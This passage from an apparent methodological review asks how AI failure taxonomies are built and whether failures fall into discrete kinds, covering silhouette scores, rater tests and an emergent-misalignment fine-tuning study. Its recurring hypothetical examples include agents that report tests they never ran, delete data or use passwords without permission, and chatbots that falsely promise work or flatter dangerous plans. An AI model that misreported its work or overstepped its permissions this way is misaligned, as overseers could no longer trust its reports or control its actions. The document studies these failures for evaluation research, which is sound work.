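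Later researchers have questioned how far these results go. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), suggest that people may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair if it seemed no worse. They would then have been right to say that they chose by quality, and position would have had only an indirect effect. Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argue that people can report their current thoughts accurately but are less reliable when they explain themselves afterwards. When Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), people noticed 80% of the swaps if an interviewer had first helped them recall how they made the choice.

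A rater who groups A with H and then says that both agents misreported their work may therefore be wrong about why they grouped them. Perhaps the rater noticed that both outputs were reports about code, and thought of the explanation later. The explanation can still help an investigator discover a category, because "misreports its own work" is a claim about the outputs. The investigator can test it on other outputs, whatever made the rater think of it.

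Inaccurate descriptions are a problem when the groups come from one set of raters' answers and the group names come from another. Suppose raters sort failures mainly by whether they involve code, but say they sorted them by honesty. A grader that relies on those explanations would count different failures from those in the groups.

The investigator can check for this with a triplet query, asking raters whether H is more like an honest report about code or more like C, in which a chatbot falsely promises background work. Raters who really group by honesty should choose C. Asking for the reason together with the choice, as the two-out-of-three query does, may also help if Ericsson and Simon are right.

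Another useful check is to have raters explain groups of failures put together at random. Johnson and colleagues' students found hypotheses that fitted nearly nine of 20 random errors on average, and about a third of the hypotheses they could check were correct. If raters explain random groups of AI failures as easily as real ones, a fluent explanation is no evidence that the failures in a group belong together.

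### When disagreement is information

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, and sometimes because they see harm differently. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations that helps to show these differing views of harm. Many people rated each conversation, and the dataset includes their gender, age group and ethnicity. It also records how the votes divide within each group, so researchers can compare different ways of combining them. The more recent studies of AI-generated images described earlier, *Whose View of Safety?* and *Just a strange pic*, also found that groups differed in what they considered harmful.

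A majority vote can hide these differences, just as it can hide a subtle bias that few workers recognise. Suppose 20% of raters belong to a group in which 80% consider a reply unsafe, while only 20% of the other raters do. A majority vote among five randomly chosen raters would flag the reply 19% of the time, compared with 94% for five raters from the group. Neither vote would show what the group had noticed, so the investigator should then ask its members what makes the reply unsafe, although a fifth of them consider it safe.

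Asking raters the same question twice can help separate mistakes from differences of opinion. If raters split 60–40 because they are all unsure and each has a 60% chance of giving the majority answer, someone who judges the same pair again a month later will give the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the split comes from two settled views, nearly everyone will give the same answer again. But raters can also be consistent and wrong, for instance if they don't know the correct drug dose in D. A pharmacist could settle what the correct dose is, but not which group D belongs in.

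Researchers also need different things from their labels. Luan and colleagues wanted to repair agents, so they needed a single diagnosis for each failure and let one person make the final decision. In and colleagues kept every expert's judgement, the reason for it, and what the expert thought the agent should have done instead. They ranked the steps by how many experts marked them, so that developers could start with the problems everyone sees. In a search for unknown categories, the steps that only one expert marked may be more interesting, as long as someone reads the reasons.

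### Testing a description on new raters

The most direct test of a description is to give it to people who had no part in writing it, and see whether they pick out the same outputs. It could work as follows:

1. Collect outputs that nobody used to write the description.
2. Have the people who proposed the category decide which of these outputs belong to it.
3. Add near misses, which resemble the category but don't belong, and some outputs in which nothing went wrong.
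4. Give new raters the description without any examples or discussion, and have them judge each output alone.
5. Report separately how many of the true cases they accept and how many of the near misses they reject.

For the description "misreports its own work", one near miss would be a chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose, because the error isn't about the chatbot's own work. Another would be an agent that truthfully reports that its tests failed. Without near misses, even a vague description such as "dishonest" could get a high score. Two annotators checked ProbeAgent's descriptions in a similar way, but only on failures, so the check could not show whether people would also apply a description to acceptable outputs.

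For a rare category, rejecting near misses matters most. Suppose raters accept 90% of true cases and reject 70% of near misses, and 1,000 outputs include ten true cases and 50 near misses. The raters would accept nine true cases and 15 near misses, so most of the outputs they accepted would be near misses. If they rejected 95% of near misses, they would accept only two or three of them.

The test needs a reasonable number of outputs. If raters reject 24 of 30 near misses, their true rejection rate could be from about 63% to 90%. If they reject 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. At one minute per output, ten raters who each judge 200 outputs would need about 33 hours in total, far less than it takes to build the taxonomy.

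A second set of raters could do the same task with a simpler description, such as "gives a false account". If they pick out the outputs equally well, the more specific wording adds nothing. The investigator should also compare results between groups of raters. If engineers apply a description correctly and other people don't, it may rely on technical knowledge that the wording leaves out.

When raters make many mistakes, the investigator can usually tell what to fix from the outputs they got wrong. For example, if several raters say the output with the wrong drug dose fits the description, the description could specify that the false statement must be about something the AI did or promised to do. The investigator should then repeat the test with other raters and other outputs, because the new wording was written to fit the first results.

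## Do failures fall into discrete categories at all?

Raters can agree on where to divide failures even if there is no natural place to divide them. People agree well on who is taller than 180 centimetres, even though height varies continuously. So a description that new raters apply consistently may mark a real division or only a convenient one. There are three main possibilities, and each would produce a different pattern in a large sample of failures.

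| Possibility | Example | What a large sample should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate kinds | Agents either report honestly or invent results | Few cases in between |
| Overlapping features | A false account may or may not also endanger a person | Most combinations of features |
| Gradients | Reports range from complete, through vague, to invented | Many cases in between, with no obvious place for a line |

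If failures come in separate kinds, a good taxonomy lists those kinds, and two careful teams should produce similar lists. If failures are combinations of features, the investigator should list the features instead of the combinations, because ten independent features, each present or absent, allow 1,024 combinations. If failures lie on gradients, any boundary is a choice, and it may be better to score how serious each failure is. More than one of these possibilities can be true at once. For example, acting without permission could be a separate kind of failure while flattery comes in degrees.

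### Why clusters are weak evidence

A clustering program can return clusters in all three cases. Some programs divide the data into as many groups as the user requests. Others look for groups of items that lie close together, and almost any sample contains some of these by chance.

The usual score for a set of clusters is the silhouette. For each item, let *a* be its average distance to the other items in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is

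s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole set is the average over all items. It is close to 1 if the clusters are tight and far apart, around 0 if they run into each other, and negative if many items are closer to another cluster than to their own.

Clusters can have a high silhouette score without a gap between them. Suppose failures are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and a clustering program splits the line in the middle. A failure at 0.25 has an average distance of 0.125 to failures in its own half and 0.5 to those in the other half, so its silhouette score is 0.75. A failure at the split scores 0. The average over the whole line is about 0.63, even though there is no gap between the halves.

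Overlapping features can produce an even higher silhouette score. If failures differ only in two yes-or-no features, every failure falls on one of four points, and treating these points as clusters gives the maximum score of 1. The clusters are real in a sense, but the two features describe the failures more simply than four categories do. The atomic clusters that Gomes and colleagues built from raters' sorts can arise in the same way.

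To tell whether failures fall into discrete categories or vary continuously, an investigator has to compare the clusters with those the same program finds in simulated data without gaps.

### FailureScope

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which AI models fail them. The failures are ordinary errors in maths, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Saban collected 18 models' results on 2,664 tasks, then kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. A program groups tasks that have similar results across the 18 models, giving much less weight to the tasks' wording. The idea is that tasks which the same models fail probably have something in common, even if they look unrelated.

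The program found 25 clusters with a silhouette score of 0.119, which Saban acknowledges is modest. A rerun gave 23 clusters and a silhouette score of 0.140.

To test whether the clusters could be due to chance, Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. This keeps each model's overall pass rate but removes any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. With the same cluster labels, the shuffled data had an average silhouette of −0.085, and no shuffle scored as high as the real data (p < 0.001). So models fail the same tasks more often than their pass rates alone would explain.

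But tasks whose difficulty varied smoothly, without a gap, would also pass Saban's test. Suppose tasks differ only in difficulty, and each model passes every task up to its own level. All 18 models would fail the hardest tasks, 17 would fail slightly easier ones, and so on. Tasks of similar difficulty would then have similar lists of results, so a program could group them, and shuffling would destroy the pattern.

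The test is also easy to pass because it reuses the labels that the program fitted to the real data, and these will nearly always fit shuffled data worse. Clustering each shuffled set from scratch would be fairer, but Saban judged that it would take too much computing time.

The number of clusters depends heavily on one setting, the weight given to the wording of the task.

| Weight of the wording | Clusters | Silhouette | Tasks left out of every cluster |
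|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.21 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.119 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.15 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.08 | 16% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 45% |

Saban writes that the silhouette determined the choice of 0.1 as the weight, but a weight of 0.3 gives a silhouette more than twice as high, with 14 clusters. The lower weight leaves out far fewer tasks, which is a reasonable argument for it. But if the tasks fell into 25 kinds with clear gaps between them, a small change in the weight should not change the number of clusters to 14 or 16.

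The method of filling in missing data matters even more. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the six task collections, and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros, the code for a failure, gives 10 clusters and raises the silhouette from 0.12 to 0.774, even though the models' behaviour is unchanged.

Some clusters may also reflect how the tests were run. All four recent models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, and 809 of these came from two collections, one of basic Python exercises and the other of multiple-choice questions. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions, while Llama 3 70B, a much older model, failed 7%. Saban tested GPT-5.4 directly but took Llama's results from a public leaderboard, so the gap seems more likely to come from differences in scoring than in ability.

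Saban checked the cluster names by having a second language model name the type of failure in 15 clusters from an earlier version. The two models agreed on 11 (kappa 0.25), and in the other four, one named poor reasoning and the other missing knowledge. The second model also judged that 93% of the tasks in arithmetic clusters fitted their cluster's name, but only 30% of those in the parts of one very large cluster did. Arithmetic errors may therefore form a fairly distinct group even if most of the others do not.

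### A silhouette of 0.92

Saban also applied the method to 363 conversations with five models and found six clusters with a silhouette of 0.92. The silhouette may be this high because there were so few models, which would make it weaker evidence of separate kinds than it looks. Saban recorded each model as passing or failing each conversation, so only 32 patterns of results are possible (2⁵). Conversations with the same pattern have identical positions and form a perfectly tight cluster. Similarly, rounding everyone's height to the nearest 20 centimetres would make height look like a set of separate kinds.

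The largest cluster contains 162 conversations that all five models failed. They test different skills, such as handling ambiguous requests and keeping to a format, and most are at the greatest conversational depth Saban tested. Another cluster contains 42 conversations that every model passed, so it isn't a category of failure. In a third cluster, only GPT-5.4 failed, which Saban attributes to a fault in the test setup. The program did not assign 26% of the conversations to any cluster.

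Saban warns that silhouette scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the numbers of clusters and models differ. The argument for the method therefore depends more on whether the clusters make sense and help with prediction.

### Stable lists

One argument for discrete categories is that the same ones keep appearing. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) used language models to find recurring errors in solutions to maths, logic and code problems. For each of six groups of problems, the method compares wrong solutions with correct ones, describes where they diverge and merges similar descriptions. Yang then repeated the procedure on random samples of 5 to 40 problems to see whether it produced the same list of five failure types.

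The lists overlapped well. Yang measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of types on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four types score 4/6, or 0.67. Average scores ranged from 0.59 to 1.00, so lists usually shared at least four of their five types. The order of importance was much less stable, with average correlations between samples ranging from 0 to 0.71, where 1 means the same order.

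Larger samples did not clearly make the list more stable. For algebra problems, the overlap was 0.59 with both five and 40 problems. Part of the stability may therefore come from the language model, which could divide a continuous range of errors in the same place every time. Yang did not test whether different models make the same types of error, or whether a different model would write the same list.

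Yang's method also treats the types as features that can occur together. It changes problems to add or remove several conditions at once and measures how much each one affects accuracy. A stable list of types could therefore describe either overlapping features or separate kinds.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue more broadly that errors are highly repetitive and fall into a few kinds. They point out that published taxonomies usually have 8 to 20 categories, even when built from hundreds of thousands of errors. On one set of programming tasks, two types of error message accounted for 86% of failures across 14 models.

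That example is weaker than it looks, because one of the two messages, "AssertionError", appears when a program runs but fails a check on its answer, and many different mistakes can cause that. Taxonomies may also be small because people find fewer categories easier to manage. The language model that built ErrorAtlas, for instance, was told to propose at most 25 categories at a time.

Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish the labels researchers choose from the underlying types of failure those labels are supposed to represent, and acknowledge that nobody has measured how well the two match. They also limit their claim to systems with a fixed set of tasks, tools and users. Across all possible uses of AI, they expect new types of failure to keep appearing.

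Their argument does suggest a useful test. They assume that the number of categories found grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined:

categories ≤ A + σ ln(failures)

where A and σ (sigma) are constants for a particular use of the system. With their cautious estimate of 1.85 for σ, and if the limit is close to the actual number, finding five more categories takes about 15 times as many failures. Finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. The number of different words in a text grows much faster than this. If categories behaved like words, ten times as many failures would give about 2.5 to 4 times as many categories.

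An investigator could test whether failures come from a limited set of kinds or features by plotting the number of categories found after 100 failures, 200 failures and so on. A curve that levels off would suggest that they do, provided the rules for what counts as a new category stay the same. Otherwise, the curve might level off because the person sorting has started to fit new failures into old categories. Arbuzov and colleagues know of no published curve of this kind for language-model errors.

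### Fixes that remove one kind of error

A better argument for real divisions is that some fixes work on one kind of error but not others. Arbuzov and colleagues collected 28 such results. In one, letting a model write and run Python programs raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 61.5% on a set of maths problems with large numbers. The remaining errors came mainly from misunderstanding the problem. In another, showing a model what happened when its code ran helped with syntax errors and missing references, but not with faulty logic.

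This evidence is more convincing than a stable list because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of names. It suggests that arithmetic slips and misunderstandings have at least partly different causes, but it doesn't show that each failure belongs to only one kind. A wrong solution can contain both, and the program would fix only the slip, so we would expect the same result if the two were overlapping features.

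Grouping errors by what fixes them also produces different categories from those in most taxonomies. The same Python tool removes some errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, lists and dates, which a taxonomy might put in five categories. If the aim is to choose fixes, it may be better to combine those five into one.

An investigator could test unsafe failures in the same way. A rule that an agent must ask before deleting anything should stop it from deleting rows without permission (B), but the agent might still report tests it never ran (A). If the rule also made the agent's reports more honest, the two failures would probably have more in common than their names suggest.

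### Predicting the failures of a new model

Categories that describe something real should help predict how a new model will behave. Saban left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the others, and predicted in which clusters the missing model would fail at least half the tasks. The best method copied the results of the most similar model. Its AUC was 0.88, meaning it had an 88% chance of ranking a randomly chosen cluster that the missing model mostly failed above one that the model mostly passed. Guessing would give 0.5, and a simple majority vote among the other models gave 0.74.

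The prediction is useful, but it doesn't require separate kinds of failure either. If tasks differ only in difficulty, models of similar ability will fail most of the same ones. This may explain much of the score, since even the majority vote does fairly well without considering how similar the models are. Saban could have tested this by predicting each result from the model's overall ability and the task's difficulty, then checking whether the clusters improve the prediction.

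The clusters also helped to choose tests. Saban ranked a new model's weaknesses more accurately with 50 tasks spread across the clusters than with 50 random tasks (a correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, against 0.34). However, the ranked weaknesses were the clusters themselves, which favours a method that deliberately samples them. With 500 tasks, choosing the most uncertain tasks and ignoring the clusters worked better (1.00 against 0.82).

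### Failures with more than one fault

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found that ordinary maths errors often fit more than one category, which should be rare if failures came in separate kinds. The study used a language model to check 1,546 wrong answers from 12 models for several types of fault, and found evidence of more than one type in 50.1% of them.

Nearly all the overlap was between two types. In "compositional collapse", a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right but a later one introduces an error that carries into the steps after it. Beesetty's program gave each answer a single label by testing for one type after another and stopping at the first match. Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order of the tests.

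About 76% of the failures had evidence of collapse and 65% had evidence of drift. If the two types were independent, about 49% would have evidence of both (0.76 × 0.65).

| Evidence found | Share of failures | Share expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both collapse and drift | 50% | 49% |
| Only collapse | 26% | 27% |
| Only drift | 15% | 15% |
| Neither | 9% | 8% |

The match is remarkably close, and it is what overlapping features predict. Separate kinds would have left the first row almost empty.

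However, some of the overlap may come from the language model applying the "collapse" label too freely. It found collapse 1.81 times as often as native speakers did when they read a sample of the same answers. Mistranslated questions explain part of the excess, and the wording of the model's instructions explains much of the rest. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions people had received, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.64. The two groups of people agreed with each other at 0.66.

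So people can recognise collapse fairly consistently, even if it often occurs with drift. Categories can overlap and still be usable, but a program that allows only one label per failure will give misleading counts.

### Are there 17 categories, 25 or 536?

ErrorAtlas has 17 categories, FailureScope has 25 clusters, and ProbeAgent produced 536 descriptions, most of which cover only one failure each. The failures came from different tasks and models, so the numbers would differ even if all three methods worked perfectly. Most of the gap probably comes from how finely each method divides failures.

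ProbeAgent gives the clearest evidence of this. Its rule for splitting loose groups raised the number of groups from 23 to 505 for the same failures, so neither number measures how many kinds of failure there are.

The best level of detail depends on what the categories are for. The method in *CritICL* (2026) helps a model avoid errors by showing it critiques of earlier errors, selected by category. The paper compares three levels of detail in the same taxonomy, and the middle level worked best. Broad categories gave more critiques to choose from but lost information about the particular error, while very narrow ones contained too few critiques.

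It makes sense to split a category in a safety taxonomy when its parts need different fixes or when one part becomes more common without the other. For example, "acted without permission" could remain one category until a new model stopped deleting data (B) but kept using passwords that nobody gave it (F).

### A test from psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem with mental disorders, which might be separate conditions or the extreme end of traits that everyone has. They developed taxometric analysis to test which is true. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) explains that clustering is a poor substitute because it imposes categories on the data without testing whether they exist.

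One common taxometric procedure compares averages above and below a cut. Suppose raters score 1,000 reports by AI agents on how much false information they contain and on how badly they would mislead a reader. The investigator sorts the reports by the first score, cuts the list at some point, and calculates how much higher the average second score is above the cut than below it. The investigator repeats this for every possible cut. If there are two kinds of report, the difference is largest near the boundary between them, because a cut anywhere else puts some of one kind with the other. If false reporting comes in degrees, the difference does not peak in the middle.

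Real data are rarely that tidy, so researchers also simulate one set of data with categories and another without, and see which looks more like the real results. Saban's test lacked this comparison, which seems to make a large difference. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 317 findings about personality and mental disorders from studies that made the comparison. Findings supporting continuous traits outnumbered those supporting categories by five to one. Studies that made the comparison were 4.88 times more likely to support continuous traits than studies that did not, which suggests that many of the older categories were false.

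The way a sample is collected can also make a continuous trait look like a category. Toffalini and colleagues simulated a single continuous trait and counted the top 1% of people as having a disorder. They then combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 who had the disorder, as many real studies do. On an index from 0 for a continuous trait to 1 for a category, the combined sample had a median score of 0.88, and none of 1,000 simulations scored below 0.80. Without the extra cases, the median was 0.47, which is inconclusive but leans slightly toward a continuous trait. An ordinary clustering method also found two groups in the combined samples, but only one in the samples without the extra cases.

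Enriching a sample with severe cases can make AI failures appear to fall into discrete categories. If an investigator adds the worst cases from users' complaints to a random sample of outputs, the result will contain many harmless outputs and many severe failures, with few in between. Any clustering program will then find a gap that the investigator created. Saban's conversations have a similar problem, with 110 at depth 0 and 96 at depth 6, but only 15 at depths 4 and 5.

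An investigator who wants to test for gaps between categories should therefore collect all the outputs in the same way and include mild and borderline cases. This is difficult for rare failures, because a random sample may contain too few of them. The investigator can still use a sample enriched with rare failures to find and name categories, but should not treat gaps in that sample as evidence that the categories are discrete.

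### Categories joined by gradients

Failures could also have many recognisable types with no gaps between them. Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, proposed this for emotions. People watched short videos from a set of 2,185 and reported how they felt, some by choosing from 34 emotion words. Cowen and Keltner concluded that the reports contained 27 types of emotion that shaded into one another. Anxiety and fear, for example, could be distinct without a boundary between them.

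For AI failures, this would mean that raters could tell typical cases apart but not draw a firm line between them. Praise for a dangerous plan (E) is different from a wrong drug dose (D). But a chatbot could praise a plan by exaggerating its chances of success, by citing a study that doesn't quite support it, or by inventing a study, and there is no clear point in that range where encouragement becomes a false account.

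Researchers disagree about the number of emotions. Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same reports in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*. One method found no clear number of clusters and another suggested five. When they used people's ratings of qualities such as pleasantness and effort instead of emotion words, they found three clusters, each a mixture of several emotions. The review *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes the criticism that Cowen and Keltner's method may favour the emotions already on the list. A study that gave raters a list of failure types could favour those types in the same way, which is another reason to let raters describe failures in their own words first.

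Even so, Azari and colleagues trained a program to predict which of nine emotion words best described a video from ratings of its other qualities. It was right 47% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A program can therefore learn to apply labels much better than chance even when clustering doesn't find the same groups. Likewise, an automatic grader that labels AI failures accurately doesn't prove that its categories are separate kinds.

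### Different failures with one cause

Failures that look unrelated may have the same cause. Some evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more broadly. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then gave the models 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (openly harmful).

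| Training | Original model | After bad examples | After corrected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The models trained on bad examples produced harmful stereotypes, discriminatory content, encouragement of violence and dangerous advice. One change in training led to all of these, though a taxonomy by harm would probably put them in different categories. Training on the correct trivia answers, which have nothing to do with violence or stereotypes, then reduced the harm. The largest trivia model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18. But retraining didn't always work, and the smallest model trained on code scored slightly higher afterwards (0.23 against 0.21).

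A change that raises or lowers several failures together suggests that they share a cause, just as a fix that removes one failure and leaves another suggests that the two have different causes. But the experiment shows only that such failures can share a cause, not that they usually do. Vaugrante and colleagues deliberately trained the models on bad examples, and they kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. In a model without this training, dangerous advice may come from missing knowledge, while stereotypes may come from the training text.

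The categories can still be useful, because dangerous medical advice and insults harm people in different ways, whatever causes them. But if failures in several categories become more common in a new model, an investigator should look for a shared cause before treating them as separate problems.

### Categories as conventions

Little of the evidence about AI concerns unsafe behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues studied it directly. Saban grouped attacks on AI agents by how often they succeeded, but nine combinations of attack and model are too few to show whether unsafe failures form separate kinds. Saban's clusters of tasks and conversations concern ordinary errors, as does the work of Yang and Beesetty, and Arbuzov and colleagues rely mostly on evidence about wrong answers in maths, code and similar tasks. Haslam, Toffalini, Cowen and their colleagues studied people. Unsafe failures may well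 be less discrete than ordinary errors, because flattery, manipulation and emotional dependence come in degrees, whereas a program either runs or doesn't. Deleting data without permission may be closer to a separate kind, although it can be unclear whether permission was given.

Categories can be useful without natural boundaries. Toffalini and colleagues make this point about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The problems it causes increase steadily with symptom severity and don't suddenly begin at any point, but doctors still need a threshold to decide whom to treat. A developer likewise has to decide which failures should delay a release. A category with a fixed definition also lets the developer compare two models, or the same model before and after a repair.

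An investigator who treats categories as conventions should allow each failure to have several labels. Raters could also score severity, so that a missing warning and an invented test result don't count as equally bad.

Investigators should also check whether a conclusion depends on the threshold for counting a report as a failure. Suppose raters score reports from 0 to 10 for how misleading they are. When the threshold is 5, one model fails on 6% of its reports and another on 4%. When it is 7, the figures are 2% and 3%. The first model misleads people more often, but the second has more serious failures. A single count would hide this, so investigators should publish the results for both thresholds or the full range of scores.
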